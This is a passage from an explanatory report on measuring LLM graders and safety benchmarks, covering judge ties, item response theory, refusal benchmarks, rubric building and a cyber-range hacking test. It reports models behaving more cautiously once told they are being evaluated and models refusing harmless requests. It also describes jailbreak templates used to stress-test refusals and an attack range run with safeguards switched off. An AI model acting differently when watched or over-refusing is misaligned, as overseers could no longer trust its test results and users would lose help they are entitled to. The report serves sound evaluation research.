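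An empty answer is even easier for a grader to catch than a grossly damaged one, so a low score for it shows little about the grader. An unrelated but fluent response is harder to catch, because a judge that rewards style may accept it. The tester also has to decide what score the fixed text should get, since on some safety tests a constant refusal is the correct response to every harmful prompt.

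### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

Developers often trust a grader because its scores correlate with human ratings. That correlation can be high even if the grader cannot tell responses to the same prompt apart, as this invented example shows.

| Response | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, response A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Easy prompt, response B | 0.85 | 0.90 |
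| Hard prompt, response A | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Hard prompt, response B | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The correlation over the four responses is 0.97 because the judge scores responses to the easy prompt higher. But the judge gives both responses to each prompt the same score, so its scores can't be used to choose between them.

Landesberg found a milder form of this in a real judge, GPT-5, which scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47. Landesberg then chose the judge's favourite response to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and measured how much of the possible improvement this captured:

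recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the chosen responses. Recovery is 0% if the judge does no better than chance and 100% if it always picks the best response. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The overall correlation therefore mostly reflected agreement on which prompts had good responses. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

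Five judges tested on a shared set of 500 prompts all had higher correlations overall than within prompts. GPT-5.2 was the best, with correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and a recovery of 69.4%. Llama-3.3-70B was the weakest, with correlations of 0.31 overall and 0.23 within prompts, and a recovery of 18.6%.

Most responses in the main experiment came from different models or instructions. In a small pilot, the same model wrote all four responses to each of 24 prompts, as happens in training. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot is too small for a precise estimate, but it supports checking a grader within prompts before using it to investigate ties. Overall agreement can still be enough to compare models' average scores over many prompts.

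### Regrading ties blind

To estimate how many ties involve responses that really differ in quality, the tester has experts or a stronger grader regrade a random sample of tied groups. The regraders shouldn't know the original scores or that the responses tied. The tester decides in advance how large a difference must be to matter, and the regraders can call responses equal. The tester also mixes in groups with known defects and groups of harmless rewrites to measure how often the regraders miss a real difference or report a false one.

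Landesberg's comparison of separate scores with head-to-head verdicts suggests that regrading can find differences between tied answers. Of the roughly 4,190 pairs whose separate scores tied, 3,662 (about seven in eight) had different reference scores. When GPT-5 saw both responses together, it chose one in 97.9% of those 3,662 pairs and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose scores were far apart.

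Many of those ties therefore came from the grading method, since the same model could distinguish the responses when it compared them directly. Seven out of eight probably overstates how often the differences matter, because the reference scores are decimals and can differ by trivial amounts.

Head-to-head comparison is not always a better check than separate scoring. In a trial with 40 prompts, Landesberg had GPT-5 compare every pair among four responses, and recovery was 68.6%, against 79.8% for separate scores. A stronger model can also share the original grader's weaknesses, especially if both were trained on similar data, so human experts should review at least part of the sample.

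### Repeating the grading

A single grading can't show whether a tie or a small gap would occur again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this by having two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, repeat the same judgements 50 times on 29 questions, each with two good responses of similar quality.

On average, 13.6% of the head-to-head verdicts went against the majority for the same pair. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the overall rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the responses varied at random between repeats, so some of the reversals may come from a bias toward one position.

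A majority vote over 11 repeats matched the majority over all 50 about 95% of the time. This shows the verdict had become stable, not that it was correct. The study covers only two older models from one company, and verdicts would probably be steadier for responses further apart in quality.

Separate scores varied too, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. Yagubyan puts the margin of error for a single score at 1.2 points. A tester who wanted an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.3 points would need to grade each response about 63 times:

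n ≈ 7.85 × 2 × 0.6² / 0.3² ≈ 63

Averaging repeated scores can break ties without making a judge much better at choosing the best response. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

*LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026), which tests an LLM judge of image segmentation, warns that a model can be "deterministic yet perceptually inert", giving steady scores that don't depend on the image. Repeated grading is therefore most useful alongside a known-difference test, which shows whether the scores change when quality does.

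### A worked case with invented counts

In this invented example, a developer samples eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a judge model scores each response from 0 to 10 against a rubric. On 200 of the prompts, all eight responses get the same score.

The tied score is 9 or 10 on 150 prompts, 0 or 1 on 20, and 5 on 30. The developer finds in the logs that 24 of the ties at 5 arose because the program could not read the judge's output and recorded a 5. After the program is repaired, 19 of these 24 groups no longer tie. The developer attributes those 19 ties to the grading software, which leaves 181 of the 200.

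**Texts.** In 21 groups, all eight responses are identical. These ties are correct, and 160 remain unexplained.

To test the judge on known differences, the developer takes responses to 50 prompts and makes three altered copies of each: one with half the text missing, one with a small but important error, and one with harmless changes of wording. The judge lowers the score of 49 of the 50 copies with missing text, 21 of the 50 with an error, and 3 of the 50 with changed wording. It can detect severe damage but misses more than half of the small errors, so the remaining ties may well hide real differences in quality.

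**Empty answers.** An empty answer scores 0 on all 50 prompts, which rules out a grader that ignores the responses completely.

**Blind regrading.** Experts examine a random 60 of the 160 unexplained groups and find a difference that matters in 27, or 45%. The developer has also mixed in 100 control groups. The experts report a difference in 45 of the 50 groups with a planted error and in 5 of the 50 groups of harmless rewrites. The usual correction for these error rates gives:

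(0.45 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.44

This means that about 70 of the 160 groups contain a difference that the judge missed.

The judge scores the 60 sampled groups five more times. The average scores no longer tie in 12 of the 27 groups where the experts saw a difference (44%) and in 14 of the 33 where they saw none (42%). These rates are nearly equal, so the new score differences look like noise.

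Adding the 19 ties caused by the software to the estimated 70 missed differences gives 89 of the 200 ties, or about 45%. The uncertainty comes from the sample of 60 groups and from the experts' two error rates. With f as their false-alarm rate (0.10), d as their detection rate (0.90) and π as the corrected share (0.44), the standard error of π is approximately:

SE = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 60 + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f) / 50 + π² × d(1 − d) / 50) / (d − f) = 0.089

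The 95% interval for the 160 groups is about 42 to 98 missed differences, so the grading accounts for between 61 and 117 of the 200 ties. The interval is slightly too wide because the formula doesn't adjust for the experts having seen more than a third of the 160 groups. If they regraded all 160, the margin of error would shrink from about 28 groups to about 15, and the remaining error would come from the experts' own mistakes.

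## Can safety evaluations separate safe models from unsafe ones?

A typical safety evaluation sends a model harmful requests and counts the share it handles safely. On some well-known tests, nearly every model does well. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 77 models' results on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Of these models, 67 scored above 95%.

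### What a near-perfect score can mean

The models may simply be safe, at least for requests of this kind. But several other explanations would produce the same scores.

A safety evaluation may fail to separate models because its requests are too blatant. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 50 forbidden requests placed inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. With one published role-play template, 11 of the models refused every request. No model had a perfect score when the results were averaged over three templates, so all 11 had weaknesses that the first template didn't expose.

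The grader may count a harmful answer as a refusal. Some benchmarks detect refusals by searching for fixed phrases, so a response that apologises and then gives harmful instructions can pass. Judge models can also be lenient. On HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* finds some evidence of a minimum pass rate that even the least safe models reach, and suggests lenient judging as the reason.

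The models may have recognised the test. The same study simulated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Their estimated safety ability rose by a median of 1.69 units, which would raise a model's pass rate from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. The experiment doesn't show how often models recognise a test without being told.

A model may also have tried to do harm and failed. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each task they complete, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Among 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) and the second-lowest score on the science questions of GPQA. Its safety score doesn't show how often it refused and how often it lacked the ability to complete the task.

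### Stretching the scale near the ceiling

Item response theory can give clearly different ability estimates to models whose raw scores are all near 100%. For the 67 models above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, Spagliardi and colleagues estimated safety abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. The estimates for two models with raw scores of 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units.

The wider scale adds less evidence than it seems to. Those two models gave 43 and 1 unsafe responses, and an ordinary significance test separates them easily. On every benchmark in the study, the rankings by ability and by raw score correlated at 0.97 or higher. Among the best models, a large difference in ability can depend on a few responses. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses would flag about ten of every 1,000 responses from a perfectly safe model, enough to move it well down the ranking.

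### Eight benchmarks, at least two traits

A high score also has to measure what the benchmark is meant to measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this with up to 192 models and eight benchmarks, using one response per item and each benchmark's own grader. It kept 5,067 of the benchmarks' 5,255 items, dropping those without usable answers and those on which all models got the same result.

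Only 3.6% of the safety items dropped out, compared with the 36.5% of IndiaFinBench items that separated no models. But 192 models are much less likely to all agree on an item than IndiaFinBench's twelve, so the lower figure doesn't make the safety items ten times as useful. An item stays in the set even if 191 of the 192 models pass it.

The study fitted a two-parameter curve to each benchmark separately, which gave each model eight ability estimates. It then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to find a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between these estimates. One trait explained 47% of the variance in the estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

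| Benchmark | What it tests | Grader | Items kept | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
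| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Health requests whose harm depends on context | Phrase matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

The 77% makes the number of traits look more certain than it is. In a second analysis, which worked directly from the items, two traits did best on one criterion, but adding a third gave modest gains on another. The study's firm conclusion is that there are at least two traits.

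The names of the traits are also questionable. The study presents them as summaries of which benchmarks go together, but the three groups also match the type of grader exactly. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the first group, smaller scoring models graded the two in the second, and phrase matching graded the two in the third. The shared grading method could explain why AdvBench, which consists of plainly harmful requests, is oddly grouped with a health benchmark under "contextual harm". The study did not regrade the responses to test this.

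### Stricter is not always safer

Models that scored well on HarmBench also tended to score well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89). Models that scored well on either one tended to score worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). So models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% of harmful requests and 15% of harmless ones. A test that contains only harmful requests ranks A first. Subtracting each model's refusal rate on harmless requests from its rate on harmful ones, as Youden's index does for graders, gives 0.39 for A and 0.75 for B, so B is much better at telling the two kinds of request apart. But B answers ten times as many harmful requests as A, and whether that is acceptable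 depends on what the requests are.

Averaging benchmarks that reward opposite tendencies hides both. When the study averaged all eight benchmarks, the ranking from 25 randomly chosen items correlated at 0.65 with the full ranking. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation to 0.82. This second average is more consistent, but it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so it is no better a measure of safety.

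### Choosing the most informative items

The same study shows that an item's estimated discrimination can be misleading. It randomly split the models in half, fitted the curves to one half and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

If an item divides the models perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so the discrimination estimate grows without limit. The study therefore used regularisation, which treats extreme values as less plausible from the start. The items then kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. Even so, a builder who picks the items that appear most discriminating should expect them to perform worse on new models.

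Fitted curves can also reveal altered behaviour. One statistic flags models that fail easy items while passing hard ones. It detected at least 80% of the runs in which a prompt had made a model more cautious on only some items, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Spagliardi and colleagues used the curves mainly to shorten safety tests. Their adaptive method estimates a model's ability, gives the model the remaining item that is most informative at that ability level, updates the estimate and repeats. They compared the resulting ranking of ten held-out models with the ranking from the full benchmark. The table shows the smallest test size they tried at which the adaptive method reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well a random selection of the same number of items did.

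| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, six selected items could replace all 5,694 for ranking models. Random items worked as well as selected ones on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a clearer benefit from adaptive selection on HarmBench, where about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with at least 18% less error than ten random ones. However, it measured errors in scores rather than rankings and used a different set of models. In that study too, the advantage shrank as tests grew longer. With 50 items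 per benchmark, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination hold only for the models they tested. A developer who reuses the six AIR-Bench items on a new generation of models can't assume they will still distinguish between models.

### A constant answer that beats five models

R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise danger in records of what an AI agent did. The model labels each of 571 records safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

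F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wang and colleagues calculated the score of a program that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. The constant answer would score higher on a test with more unsafe records, reaching 0.89 if 80% were unsafe.

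F1 does not directly count the safe records that a model labels correctly. Specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels safe, and balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall. The table compares two constant answers with two models. The approximate figures are calculated from the specificity and balanced accuracy that Wang and colleagues report.

| Respondent | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
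|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1 | 0 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 | 0.04 | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.702 | 0.76 |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini have nearly the same F1 score, even though Llama-3.1-8B labeled nearly every record unsafe, while o3-mini correctly labeled almost all the safe records and about half of the unsafe ones. Specificity alone would be as easy to game as F1, since a program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score. Testers can detect a program that always gives the same answer, whether "safe" or "unsafe", by reporting recall and specificity together or by reporting balanced accuracy.

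Wang and colleagues also found that R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent ranked the same 18 models differently. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in its data. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge specificity. Recognising danger and declining to cause it are different abilities, so the tests can disagree without any of them being faulty. But a developer who replaced one score with another could choose a different model.

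Small samples can make such disagreements look more systematic than they are. The correlation between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity was −0.64 across the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across all 18.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm. They varied in whether the judge assessed a response claim by claim or gave one overall verdict, and in whether it was given the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

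The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful varied by 24.2 percentage points, from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording alone, with the same structure and role, changed it by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's share changed by only 2.1 points, so the gap between the two models was about 10 points under one wording and 32 under another.

The wording of a judge's instructions can create a tie between two models, as it did for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under one set of instructions, the judge found 26.6% of GLM-5's responses harmful and 19.4% of Sonnet's. Under another, the rate was 18.1% for both models. Under a third, GLM-5 looked slightly safer. Sonnet was grading its own responses, which may have affected its rates.

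Zhang didn't compare the verdicts with human labels, so the study can't show whether the tie or the seven-point gap is closer to the truth. The disagreement is concentrated in copyright requests, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the 12 sets of instructions, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so those requests alone can move the average rate by about ten points. A tester who cares mainly about chemical and biological weapons would get much steadier results by reporting that category separately.

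Under all 12 sets of instructions, DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest. To test how much the ranking depended on the choice of requests, Zhang redrew the requests at random 1,000 times. In 83.6% of the redraws, the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet differed between at least two sets of instructions. MiniMax's first place was also sensitive to the choice of requests, because its order with GPT-4.1 reversed in 51.5% of the redraws.

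### Changing the judge

Zhang also divided the instructions among three judge models. The average Kendall's tau between two rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.74, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording.

Two judges can agree on most responses and still leave the ranking of models unsettled. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested small models with at most 4 billion parameters. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B graded the HarmBench responses of 16 models, giving 0 for a harmful response, 1 for a safe refusal and 0.5 for anything else. The two judges gave the same label to 75% of the responses, and in only 4% did one choose "harmful" and the other "safe".

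GPT-4o gave the middle label to 55% of the responses and Llama gave it to 47%. Small models often write text that is off-topic or makes no sense, which is hard to score. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the ranking several times: they counted the middle label as harmful, as safe, or at several values in between, or left it out. Across these choices, the average model's rank varied by 7.44 places with GPT-4o's labels and 4.50 places with Llama's. These shifts come from changing the scoring rule for each judge's labels, so they don't measure the effect of switching judges.

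Scoring individual responses at 0.5 also creates ties between very different models. A model that answers every request with nonsense averages 0.5, and so does one that refuses half of the requests and gives full instructions for the rest.

On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests, the judges rarely used the middle label, and the average rank varied by about one place. But they contradicted each other outright on 11% of the responses, more often than on HarmBench. These contradictions went in both directions almost equally often, so they would largely cancel out in an average over all the models, but they could still reverse the order of two models with close scores.

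### Swapping requests and scorers

A safety benchmark combines a set of requests with a scorer, which is a judge model and its instructions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) paired the requests from each of five benchmarks with the scorer from each, and tested all 25 combinations on 13 open models. They generated each response once and reused it for every scorer, so any difference between scorers on the same requests came from the scoring.

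Changing the scorer affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did. The median standard deviation of the unsafe rate was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across requests. The difference held for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample is small.

The scorer from ForbiddenQuestions, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, was nearly useless for comparing models. It flagged 97.4% of the responses to the benchmark's own requests, while the other four scorers flagged between 12% and 45% of the same responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left this scorer out when they ranked the models.

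Three of the 13 models were "abliterated", meaning someone had edited them to remove their tendency to refuse. Two of these ranked among the four least safe models whichever requests and scorer Khan and Hadfield-Menell used. Gemma-2-IT always ranked among the three safest. The middle ranks varied much more, especially for models fine-tuned for a profession. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions.

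Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. Rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms. A model's privacy ranking therefore depended more on which benchmark tested it than on anything specific to privacy.

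### Why separating extremes is not enough

Checking whether a scorer ranks an abliterated model last tests it on a known difference, but a very large one, because abliteration suppresses a model's refusals. A scorer can pass this test and still fail to separate two ordinary models.

Three hypothetical models give unsafe responses to 80%, 12% and 10% of requests. A weak judge flags 35% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones, so it flags 29%, 8.6% and 8.0% of the models' responses overall. On a test of 400 requests, the gap between the least safe model and the safest is 21 points, about eight standard errors. The gap between the two safer models is 0.6 points, or 0.3 standard errors. A tester would need about 33,000 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting that smaller gap.

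A perfect judge would help by showing the true gap of two points, but that gap is still less than one standard error on 400 requests. The tester would need about 3,800 requests per model to detect it reliably. HarmBench has 400 requests and Simple Safety Tests has 100.

High rank correlations can hide the same weakness. Suppose a test ranks ten models but swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. It gets all five of those comparisons wrong, but its rank correlation with the true order is still 0.94. The 0.90 that Spagliardi and colleagues used as their target is therefore good enough to find the least safe models in a varied group, but it is little help in choosing between two leading models, which is often the decision a developer faces.

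### A test with an objective outcome

Some safety evaluations don't need a judge's opinion. In a cyber range, a model attacks a simulated computer network, and the state of the network shows whether it got in. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range AISI has built so far. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company network, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in.

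Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

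The success rate separates the two generations completely, even with so few runs. Easier tests separated them less well. On shorter, single tasks, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks, and 52% and 51% on evading detection. AISI's older range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, also left little room for a newer model to score higher, because GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

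The success rate on Zero Energy cannot separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models did break in on every run, so their identical scores are not a grading error. The range was too easy for them, and there were few runs. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 74% to 100%, and eleven in eleven with 72% to 100%. The median times and costs do separate the models, with GPT-6.2 Astra's less than half of GPT-6 Astra's on both measures.

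An objective outcome still depends on how testers set up the test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore show what the models can do under favourable conditions, but not whether the public versions would refuse to try. Two models with equal success rates on the range could still pose very different risks in use.

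## What makes an evaluation separate models better, and at what cost?

Scores can become more varied without becoming more informative. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the gaps and the noise by ten. Adding a random decimal to each score breaks every tie, but puts only about half of the tied pairs in the right order. A change to an evaluation separates models better only if it puts more pairs in the right order, judged by something other than the new scores, or makes real gaps larger relative to the noise.

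### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

Keeping only a judge's likeliest score can hide a difference, as *TrustJudge* points out. The alternative is to multiply each score by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9:

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Likeliest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7 | 7.2 |
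| Answer B | 5% | 35% | 55% | 5% | 7 | 6.6 |

The answers tie on the likeliest score, but A has the higher average. Averages almost never tie exactly, so the useful measure is how often the better answer has the higher average in pairs that tied on the likeliest score.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured this on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be preferred. The judge's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and on 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. In those ties, the average of the score distribution was higher for the preferred response 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama-3.1-8B. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

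Breaking ties explains nearly all of the improvement. The study counts a tie as half right, so the expected gain is 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 points for GPT-4o and 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 points for Llama. The measured gains were 4.0 points (from 84.0% to 88.0%) and 7.1 points (from 72.2% to 79.3%). Most of the new differences were therefore real, although more than a quarter of the broken ties went in the wrong direction.

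Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges, two datasets and several ways of asking for a verdict. Averaging helps less when the judge explains its reasoning before scoring, because the explanation commits the judge to one score and leaves less probability on the others. With Llama-3.1-8B, explaining first reduced the gain from 7.1 points to 3.1.

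Averaging needs no extra gradings, but it requires access to the judge's token probabilities. A developer who wants written reasons as well as scores may lose some of the benefit.

### Longer scales and fractions

A longer scale is a poor substitute for averaging. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often (20% of pairs) and its accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24% of pairs, but its accuracy stayed at about 72%, so the longer scale spread out its scores without helping it tell better responses from worse ones.

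In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three grading scales by having 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the 0–5 scale was not necessarily the coarsest.

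The best scale also varied between benchmarks. It was 0–10 on MT-Bench and 0–100 on STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so chance could explain some of these differences. Agreement across varied items is also weak evidence that a judge can separate responses to the same prompt.

Changing the scale takes almost no effort, but old and new scores may no longer be comparable. On MT-Bench, Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores from the three scales to a common range. Agreement among the three sets of scores averaged 0.740, but was only 0.479 for Mistral-7B. A tester therefore can't assume that 8 out of 10 means the same as 4 out of 5.

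Allowing fractional scores can spread a grader's scores out much more while improving their accuracy only slightly. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Gemma3 27B graded the research quality of 2,780 journal articles from their titles and abstracts, on a scale from 1 to 4. In one typical run with whole numbers, it gave 2,643 of them a 3, so two articles chosen at random would tie about 91% of the time. When the instructions allowed fractions, the model used between 14 and 18 different scores, and in one such run only about 21% of pairs would tie.

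The ranking improved much less than the drop in ties suggests. Its average correlation with an expert's scores rose from 0.348 to 0.377, while the chance that a second grading would give an article a different score rose from 3.1% to 29.3%. Both correlations use the average of ten gradings. Averaging had already broken some of the whole-number ties, so fractions might help more when each article is graded only once. With ChatGPT 4.1-mini, however, instructions that allowed fractions did worse than the other instructions.

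Averaging scores from differently worded instructions worked more consistently. For ChatGPT, scores from a single set of instructions had an average correlation of 0.400 with the expert, and averaging all 58 sets raised it to 0.523. Part of that gain comes from using 58 gradings instead of one. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, reached 0.486 with a single grading, about 70% of the improvement from averaging all 58.

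### Criteria drawn from different solutions

Finer scores cannot reveal a difference that the rubric doesn't cover. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas, while another pastes in the same numbers as constants. Only the formulas will update when the data change, but the attempts tie if the rubric's only criterion is that the totals are correct.

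RubricCraft uses attempts at a task to look for such gaps. A judge grades each attempt on each criterion and cites its evidence. An analyser then looks for differences between attempts that no criterion covers, criteria that penalise good solutions, and criteria too vague to apply. Another model repairs the rubric, and the cycle repeats until the rubric passes the checks or the process reaches its round limit.

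Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the resulting rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three models. As a control, they had the same model write a plain rubric from the task and the source workbook. The same judge applied both rubrics to the same outputs. They measured correctness separately with the benchmark's checker, which compares cells with a reference workbook, and counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched.

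| Measure | Plain rubric | RubricCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that passed | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Outputs accepted by the checker that failed | 2.6% | 0% |
| Pairs of unequal accuracy that tied or came out in the wrong order | 53.9% | 34.1% |
| Tasks with a clear difference between models' scores | about 44% | about 44% |
| Gap between the highest and lowest model averages | 10.2 points | 4.9 points |
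| Gap between GPT-6 Astra's outputs that the checker accepted and rejected | 12.2 points | 18.0 points |

The plain rubric spread the models' average scores twice as widely as the other rubric did, but its scores followed correctness less closely. Most of the extra spread came from debugging tasks, where it gave one model much higher scores than the other two. Both rubrics showed many more differences between models than the checker's pass/fail verdict, which separated them on only 13% of tasks.

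Hasanbeig and colleagues randomly resampled the tasks many times, keeping the two rubrics' results for each task paired. This gave a 95% interval of 6.7 to 19.5 points for RubricCraft's reduction in wrong outputs passed. When they had the judge grade GPT-6 Astra's outputs three times, RubricCraft passed fewer wrong outputs than the plain rubric each time, but its numerical grades varied more between repeats.

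These gains are not good evidence that comparing solutions produces better criteria. The main version of RubricCraft used only one attempt per task. The model that wrote its rubrics could also see how the reference workbook differed from the source, which the author of the plain rubric could not. The first draft of each rubric, before any repairs, performed about as well as the final version.

When Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired the rubrics using attempts from all three models, the share of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs that passed rose from 32.1% to 40.6%. Some of this increase reflects faults in the reference workbooks. AI reviewers examined 19 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. They also found the reference was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. In at least one harmful repair, the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

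Building a rubric took an average of 13.9 model requests and 575,000 tokens per task, but it only has to be done once. Later evaluations need only an ordinary grading pass. Recalculating the workbooks before grading had a similar effect and took less compute. The judge had been reading workbooks saved without computed values, and once they were recalculated, the share of wrong outputs that RubricCraft's rubrics accepted fell by about 16 to 18 percentage points.

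### When a criterion splits responses on the wrong thing

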